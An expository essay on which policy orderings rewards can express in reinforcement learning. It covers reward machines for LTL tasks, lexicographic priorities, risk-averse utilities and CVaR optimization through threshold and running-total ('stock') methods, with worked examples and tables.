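Some tasks need memory in both the policy and the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* describes a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can wait at its starting point or drive to the station, and from the station it returns to the start. The car needs memory because without it, it either never goes or keeps going back. A limit-average Markov reward can't express the task, because a car that visits once and then waits forever has the same long-run average as one that never visits. The paper's solution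 is a reward machine that tracks whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one.

With a discount, memory alone would not make all the successful policies tie above the one that never visits. A car that waits n steps before its visit has the same first n steps as a car that never visits, so under any bounded discounted reward the difference between their values shrinks to zero as n grows. A discounted reward machine could still make success optimal, for instance by rewarding the first visit and penalizing a second, but it would give early visits a higher value than late ones.

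### When the designer doesn't know the probabilities

The same continuity causes a more serious problem if the designer has to choose the reward before knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues ask whether a reward can always lead the agent to the policy most likely to reach a goal, whatever those probabilities turn out to be. They prove that no discounted reward machine can do this in general, and note that the proof also covers bounded rewards with unlimited memory.

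In their example, the agent chooses between a direct route and a waiting room. Suppose the direct route reaches the goal with probability 0.99 and otherwise fails for good, while the waiting room leads to the goal with probability 0.01 at each step. Waiting is the better choice, because it eventually succeeds with probability 1. But if the agent earns 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the direct route has value 0.99 and the waiting room only 0.083.

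The designer could correct this by rewarding the agent for entering the waiting room. But her reward must also work in an environment where the waiting room never leads to the goal and the direct route always does, so there it must favor the direct route by some margin. Discounted values change very little if the waiting room's chance of leading to the goal at each step rises from zero to a tiny positive number and the direct route's chance of success falls slightly below 1. The agent then still takes the direct route, although waiting has become the surer way to reach the goal.

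A limit-average reward machine solves the problem by giving 1 at every step once the agent has reached the goal, so that the long-run average equals the probability of success. Alur and colleagues left open whether limit-average machines can handle every temporal-logic formula. They showed that a machine that only observes labels, such as "at the goal", can't handle the requirement that an event happen infinitely often, because the event may happen so rarely that the average reward barely differs from that of a trajectory on which it never happens. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* settled the question with a construction that works for every formula. Its machines can observe the environment's states and actions directly, and the designer doesn't need to know the probabilities.

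### Three leaving probabilities

Memory does help with a finite part of the first ordering. Suppose the designer compares only α = 0, α = ½ and α = 1, and wants α = 0 to rank above the other two, which should tie.

A Markov reward already fails here. Under any such reward, the value of α is a weighted average of the values of the two extreme policies:

V(α) = w·V(0) + (1−w)·V(1), where w = (1−α)(1−γ)/(1−γ(1−α)).

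The weight w falls steadily from 1 to 0 as α rises from 0 to 1. As α rises, the value therefore either always rises, always falls, or never changes. This means α = ½ and α = 1 can have the same value only if α = 0 has that value too.

A reward that counts steps can express the ordering. It gives a total of 0 if the agent leaves at the first step, −1 if it leaves at the second and +1 if it stays through both. The values are

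- V(0) = 1,
- V(½) = ½·0 + ¼·(−1) + ¼·1 = 0,
- V(1) = 0.

The discounted reward only has to be nonzero at the second step. With γ = 0.9, the reward at that step is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for staying and about −1.11 for leaving. A reward machine needs three states, one for the first step, one for the second and one for all later steps.

For other values of α, this reward is a poor measure of how well the agent does. The value is (1−α)(1−2α), which is lowest at α = ¾, so an agent that leaves with probability ¾ at each step scores worse than one that leaves immediately. An agent with α = 0.01 has a value of 0.97, almost the maximum.

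Adding α = 0.01 to the list of tied policies requires one more step of counting and much larger rewards. One solution gives totals of 0, 99 and −199 for leaving at the first, second and third steps, and 1 for staying through all three:

| Probability of leaving | Tie at ½ and 1 | Tie at 0.01, ½ and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | −9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.125 | 9.25 |
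| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second reward ranks the four listed policies correctly but gives α = 0.75 more than nine times the value of never leaving. In general, n positive values of α require at most n steps of counting. But if the margin stays at 1, the bound above means that the rewards must grow without limit as the smallest of these values approaches zero. This is why having a reward that works for each finite list doesn't guarantee one that works for the whole continuum.

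These rewards are also unsafe if the agent can see the step count. Under the first reward, the agent can stay for two steps, receive the full 1 and then leave. Under the second, its best plan is to leave at the second step and collect 99.

### Strict priorities

Subramani and colleagues' other ordering, in Proposition B.37, is lexicographic. The agent makes one choice in a first state, another in a second state, and then stays in a third state forever. Let p be the probability that it takes action a1 in the first state and q the probability that it takes a1 in the second. A policy with a higher p is always better, and q matters only if two policies have the same p.

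No function that assigns a real number to each policy can represent this ordering. Suppose some function J did:

1. For each p, the policy with q = 1 beats the policy with q = 0, so J(p, 0) and J(p, 1) are the ends of an interval with positive length.
2. If p′ is larger than p, then J(p′, 0) is larger than J(p, 1). The interval for p′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for p, and no two intervals overlap.
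3. Every interval of positive length contains a rational number. Choosing one from each interval gives a different rational number for every p between 0 and 1.
4. This is impossible, because there are uncountably many values of p but only countably many rational numbers.

The proof makes no assumption about how J works, so it rules out unlimited memory, unbounded rewards, limit averages, trajectory scores and nonlinear functions of the expected reward. It also rules out assigning a number directly to each policy, the method that could separate policies that differ only in unvisited states.

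For rewards, continuity gives a shorter proof. There are only four trajectories up to the third state, so the expected value of any trajectory score changes continuously with p. A policy with p slightly above ½ and q = 0 must have a higher value than the policy with p = ½ and q = 1. Letting p approach ½ shows that the policy with p = ½ and q = 0 has at least as high a value as the one with p = ½ and q = 1, but the ordering requires it to be strictly worse. This proof still works if p must be rational, whereas the interval argument fails because there are then only countably many policies.

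### A second reward instead of memory

Two Markov rewards are enough to express the ordering if the designer compares them in order of priority. The first gives 1 for a1 in the first state, and the second gives 1 for a1 in the second state. A policy's values under these rewards are p and γq.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* explains this with a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. If preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, except possibly continuity, they can be represented by a list of expected utilities compared lexicographically. The lexicographic ordering violates only continuity, whereas the coin-toss tasks violated independence. The paper extends the theorem to sequences of events. If preferences about the future also don't depend on past events, each event has a fixed list of rewards, so no memory is necessary.

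The paper's motivation is safety. Its "Safety First" axiom describes an outcome so bad that any nonzero probability of it is worse than any gamble among safe outcomes. In the paper's example, an agent gives up a high reward to reduce the risk of an unsafe outcome, but pursues the reward when both directions are equally safe.

Taken literally, this priority requires the agent to give up any amount of the second reward for the slightest improvement in the first. If it has to estimate the risks from experience, two estimates will rarely be exactly equal, so the second reward will hardly ever affect its choice. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* mentions an earlier algorithm that allows some slack in each objective.

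### Small weights

For a finite list of policies, the designer can combine the two rewards into one by giving the second a small weight ε. The totals for the four deterministic policies are then 1 + ε for π11, 1 for π12, ε for π21 and 0 for π22. Any ε between 0 and 1 puts them in the required order. The combined reward is an ordinary Markov reward, with 1 for a1 in the first state and ε/γ for a1 in the second.

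The same method works for any finite list, including lists of random policies. Let g be the smallest nonzero difference between the policies' values under the first reward and M the largest difference under the second. If ε is less than g/M, the second reward can never outweigh a difference in the first.

A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so a small enough weight also gives the right optimal policies. Allowing random policies doesn't change this, because the occupancy measure of a random memoryless policy is a mixture of the occupancy measures of deterministic memoryless policies. As with never leaving, the only difficulty is ranking policies that are not optimal.

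Over the whole continuum of policies, every weight is too large. For any weight ε between 0 and 1, the policy with p = ½ + ε/2 and q = 0 should rank above the one with p = ½ and q = 1, but it gets a lower total, ½ + ε/2 compared with ½ + ε.

A computer stores probabilities with limited precision, so in practice the list of policies is finite. If it stores p to 16 decimal places, a weight below 10⁻¹⁶ ranks all the policies correctly. But a learning agent could not detect a reward that small among noisy estimates of the first reward.

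## Ordering policies by risk

A designer often starts with a sensible reward, such as money earned, but doesn't want to judge policies only by their average return. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second policy averages 5.5.

Whether memory helps depends on how she measures risk. Suppose she scores each trajectory by some function of its return, meaning the discounted total of the original reward, and then averages the scores. A reward that remembers the running total can then express her ordering. But if she judges a policy by the average of its worst outcomes, no memory is enough in general. (Calculations below without a cited source are derivations.)

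### Utility functions and Markov rewards

Economists often model risk aversion with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the return G grows. Skalse and Abate consider the standard ones, each with a constant α > 0:

- exponential utility, 1 − e^(−αG);
- isoelastic utility, (G^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α), or ln G when α = 1;
- quadratic utility, G − αG², for returns small enough that it is still rising.

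(They print the exponential without the minus sign, which would make utility fall as the return rises, but their result covers both signs.)

They ask whether a designer could build such a function into a new Markov reward. They prove in Theorem 2 that if γ is at least 1/2 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, their returns satisfy G₁ = b·G₂ + a for some constants a and b, with b positive. A Markov reward that preserves the original order can therefore only shift or rescale the original return, so no Markov reward has any of the listed utilities as its return unless the original reward is trivial.

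Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, but the theorem does need some such condition. With one state, three actions and γ = 0.2, giving the actions rewards of 0, 1 and 2 ranks all trajectories the same way as giving them rewards of 0, 1 and 3. In both cases, the first step at which two trajectories differ decides which has the higher return, because later steps can make up at most three quarters of the difference. Yet the returns under the two rewards are not related by a shift and rescaling.

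The result about utilities, though, holds for every γ between 0 and 1. Under a Markov reward, replacing a worse first step with a better one adds the same amount to the return whatever happens later, but under a strictly concave utility, it adds less to the utility when the later rewards are high.

"All trajectories" here means every infinite sequence of state-action pairs, including those the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate point out that a Markov reward can produce any function of the return in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, because the state itself records the history. They consider this exception unimportant in practice because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward wouldn't carry over to another one.

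The theorem also concerns returns, but a reward can rank policies correctly without matching the utility of every trajectory. For example, in a deterministic environment each deterministic policy has a single return, so any increasing utility function ranks these policies exactly as the original reward does.

### A target that recreates the XOR task

Suppose an agent makes two investments, one after the other. Each time, a1 pays 1 for certain and a2 pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. The environment shows each payment in an intermediate state where the agent has nothing to decide, and the second choice always takes place in the same state. The payments are scaled to cancel the discounting. The four policies then compare as follows, with α = 1 for the exponential utility:

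| Policy | Possible totals | Average total | Exponential utility | Chance of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 2 | 2 | 0.865 | 0 |
| π12 | 1 or 4 | 2.5 | 0.807 | 1/2 |
| π21 | 1 or 4 | 2.5 | 0.807 | 1/2 |
| π22 | 0, 3 or 6 | 3 | 0.724 | 1/4 |

A designer who wants a total of at least 4 prefers π12 and π21 to the other two. This is the XOR task, so no Markov reward can express it.

A reward machine can express this ordering by storing whether the first payment was 0, 1 or 3, then giving a reward of 1 at the second payment if the total reaches 4. The same method works for other utility functions if the machine gives a reward equal to each change in the utility of the running total and cancels the discounting as before.

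Whether a Markov reward can express the ordering in the exponential column depends on which policies the designer compares. A Markov reward of 1 for a1 and 0 for a2, scaled so that both choices count equally, ranks the four deterministic policies correctly. But a policy that tosses a fair coin at each choice has an exponential utility of 0.801, slightly below that of π12 and π21. Any Markov reward that ties π12 and π21 gives the coin-tossing policy the same value as them, so no Markov reward can express the ordering once random policies are included.

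An agent maximizing exponential utility can choose the best action without knowing its running total, because earlier earnings multiply e^(−αG) by the same factor whatever it does next. With discounting, it may need to know the step, because later gambles count for less. The reward that expresses the utility still depends on the total, so a reward may need a memory that the best policy doesn't use.

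### How many totals to remember

If the designer wants at least ten successes and doesn't discount them, the machine can stop counting at ten and needs only 11 states. Other utilities need unlimited memory to match the score of every trajectory. Suppose the agent can earn 0 or 1 at each step, with discounting, and the utility is quadratic and concave. After n steps there are at least n + 1 possible totals, since the agent may have earned nothing or a single 1 at any of the n steps. Because the utility is concave, the same future rewards add less to the score when the total so far is higher. A machine in the same state after two histories would add the same amount to both scores, so it needs a separate state for each total, and the number of totals grows without limit.

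As shown earlier, some finite memory is still enough to order any finite list of policies, but it may have to be large. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* that if every trajectory has a different total, the number of totals grows exponentially with the number of steps.

They avoid this growth by rounding each reward to a multiple of θ. They aim to train an agent that copies an expert's attitude to risk as well as its average performance. They prove that for any policy, however it uses the past, some policy that looks only at the current state, the step and the running total has exactly the same distribution of returns. With rewards between 0 and 1 over H steps, rounding leaves roughly H/θ possible totals. The resulting distribution of returns differs from the expert's by at most Hθ in Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one has to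 move probability to turn one distribution into another. With 100 steps and θ = 0.001, that means about 100,000 totals and an error of at most 0.1. Ignoring the total can lead to a much larger error. In one of their examples, with only three steps, every policy that ignores the total is at least 0.5 away from the expert.

Rounding is less safe when the utility is discontinuous, as it is when the objective is the chance of reaching a target. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or earn nothing and wait. The agent's objective is to maximize the probability that its discounted return is above 0. Waiting one more step never lowers this probability as long as the agent collects eventually, so a method that improves the policy step by step may choose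 to wait forever, which leaves that probability at 0.

The score jumps in a way that no bounded discounted reward can reproduce, as in the previous section's example of never leaving the start state. A utility function whose slope never exceeds L avoids this problem. A reward of size r at step t changes the discounted total by γᵗr, so it changes the utility by at most Lγᵗr. Dividing that change by γᵗ gives the new reward, which is at most Lr.

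### Giving every trajectory its own return

A designer can choose a Markov reward whose return records the entire trajectory. Subramani and colleagues use such a reward to prove the equivalence mentioned earlier between functions of a Markov reward's return and arbitrary trajectory scores. Their Theorem 3.1 also shows that functions of several rewards' returns can express exactly the same policy orderings.

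They number the environment's n possible transitions from 0 to n − 1 and use these numbers as rewards, with a discount factor γ below 1/n. If two trajectories first differ at step s, their discounted rewards at that step differ by at least γˢ. All later steps together can offset at most γˢ·γ(n−1)/(1−γ), which is less than γˢ because γ < 1/n. So no two trajectories have the same return.

In the two-state environment with γ = 0.1, the designer can assign rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the pairs (s0, a1), (s0, a2), (s1, a1) and (s1, a2), respectively. Each digit of the return then identifies the pair visited at that step, so remembering the running total amounts to remembering the whole history. The return is 0.2020… for π11, 0.3030… for π12, 1.2121… for π21 and 1.3131… for π22. A function that maps 0.3030… and 1.2121… to 1, and the other two returns to 0, expresses the XOR task.

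The construction requires numbers with infinitely many digits and a function that may jump arbitrarily. As Subramani and colleagues acknowledge, computers store only finitely many digits. Standard floating-point numbers hold about 16 decimal digits, so with γ = 0.1 the return would distinguish only about the first 16 steps.

It also lets the designer choose the discount factor. If the environment fixes γ at 0.9, some trajectories in the two-state environment share a return under every Markov reward. Skalse and Abate's proof relies on the same fact, that when γ is at least 1/2, combining two transitions in different orders produces every return between the two extremes. Subramani and colleagues instead need a γ small enough to leave gaps between the possible returns.

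### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 1/2, it is the average of the worst half. (Authors often define it as the expected return given that the return is at or below a cutoff. That is correct for continuous distributions, but when many outcomes fall exactly on the cutoff, only some of them belong to the worst half.)

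Suppose the agent makes one choice. Action a1 pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 8 otherwise, while a2 pays 4 for certain. The worst half of a1's outcomes consists of equal parts 0 and 8, so both actions have a CVaR of 4. If the agent tosses a fair coin between them, it receives 0 with probability 1/8, 4 with probability 1/2 and 8 with probability 3/8. The worst half now contains all of the 0s and three quarters of the 4s, and its average is

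(1/8·0 + 3/8·4)/(1/2) = 3.

The designer therefore ranks the coin below both actions. As in the no-mixing task, this violates the independence axiom, so no reward, even one with memory, can express the ordering.

The failure also occurs when all the policies compared are deterministic. Suppose a fair coin toss puts the agent in s0 or s1, where it faces the same choice between a1 and a2. Policies π11 and π22 each have a CVaR of 4, while π12 and π21 take each action half the time and have a CVaR of 3. The acceptable set {π11, π22} is the mirror image of the XOR task with one state per trajectory, so no reward can express it either.

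Variance leads to the same problem. If a1 always gives a reward of 0 and a2 always gives a reward of 2, both have zero variance, but a fair coin toss between them has a variance of 1. Ranking policies by low variance alone therefore puts both a1 and a2 above the mixture, which is the no-mixing task.

### Searching over a threshold

Memory can still help the agent find a policy with the highest CVaR. The method uses a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. For the worst half, it says that the CVaR of a return X is the highest value, over all thresholds s, of

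E[s − 2·max(s − X, 0)].

For another fraction α, the 2 becomes 1/α. The term max(s − X, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which the return misses the threshold. For a fixed s, the expression is the expected value of a function of the return, so a reward that tracks the running total can express it. In the example, it gives these scores:

| Threshold s | a1 | a2 | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
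| 16/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest over all s | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The only best action is a1 at s = 8 and a2 at s = 4. To maximize CVaR, the designer finds the best policy for each threshold and keeps the one with the highest score. This works because maximizing over policies and thresholds gives the same result in either order.

No single threshold reproduces the ordering. The two actions tie at s = 16/3, but the coin ties with them there. All three policies also tie at any s of 0 or less, because no return falls below s and every policy scores s. The bottom row of the table ranks all three policies correctly, but it takes the highest score for each policy separately, so its values don't come from one reward.

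### Tracking the shortfall

Over many steps, this method requires a policy that can respond to the rewards received so far. An agent that has already reached the threshold has nothing to gain from further rewards, while one far below it may need them. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that adding one number to the state, the agent's distance from the threshold, is enough. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), later work extended the idea to general expected utilities and to spectral risk measures, which average over all outcomes but can give more weight to bad ones. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses spectral measures with agents that learn the whole distribution of returns.

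Ávila Pires and colleagues call the added number the "stock". At each step, the new stock is the sum of the old stock and the new reward, divided by γ. They prove that their methods can optimize an objective over a fixed number of steps if it satisfies two conditions. Mixing starting situations must not reverse a preference that holds in each of them, and multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse a preference either. If an objective violates either condition, choosing the best action one step at a time fails in some environment. CVaR violates the mixing condition, as the version with two starting states shows, but the shortfall from a fixed threshold satisfies both. They also trained a single agent to reach different chosen final scores in the video game Pong, using the initial stock to set the target score.

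In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the information about risk arrives only at the end of the trajectory, which makes learning difficult. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, instead reward the agent at each step for reducing its shortfall. If the threshold is 8 and there is no discounting, a first payment of 3 earns a reward of 3, and a second payment of 7 earns only 5, because only 5 of the shortfall remained. These rewards add up to the starting shortfall minus the final one, so the best policy for any given threshold stays the same.

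Muni and colleagues also show that they can restrict the distance from the threshold to a bounded range without affecting the optimum. They divide this range into a grid and bound the resulting error. One run of their algorithm finds policies for every starting threshold, and therefore for every fraction α. They warn that most methods that adjust a policy by gradient steps search only memoryless policies, which can miss the optimum. They also warn about methods that avoid the extra number by applying a risk measure again at every step, because the result need not match the worst outcomes of the total return and often makes the agent too cautious.

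The same two-part search works for other risk measures. Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, use it for a class that includes variance. The variance of X is the lowest value of E[(X − m)²] over all numbers m, so m serves as the threshold. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the threshold method to rewards learned from human feedback. Its policies choose actions based on the current state and the remaining threshold, which the agent can calculate from its history.

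### An optimum without the ordering

Skalse and Abate define tasks as orderings because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments. A reward should therefore also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. The threshold reward does not meet this standard because, at s = 8, it gives a2 a score of 0 even though a2's CVaR is as high as a1's.

However, a policy's score can't exceed its CVaR, whichever threshold the designer chooses, because CVaR is the highest score over all thresholds. The score can underestimate CVaR, which may lead her to reject a good policy. If she has found the best threshold and training stops at a policy whose score is within 0.1 of the maximum, that policy's CVaR is also within 0.1 of the highest possible.

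The method also gives her only some of the acceptable policies. In the version with two starting states, a threshold of 8 makes π11 the only optimal policy, and a threshold of 4 makes π22 the only one. If she needs just one policy with the highest CVaR, the reward from either threshold is enough. But no reward can express her task if she wants to let the agent choose between π11 and π22 while ruling out π12 and π21.
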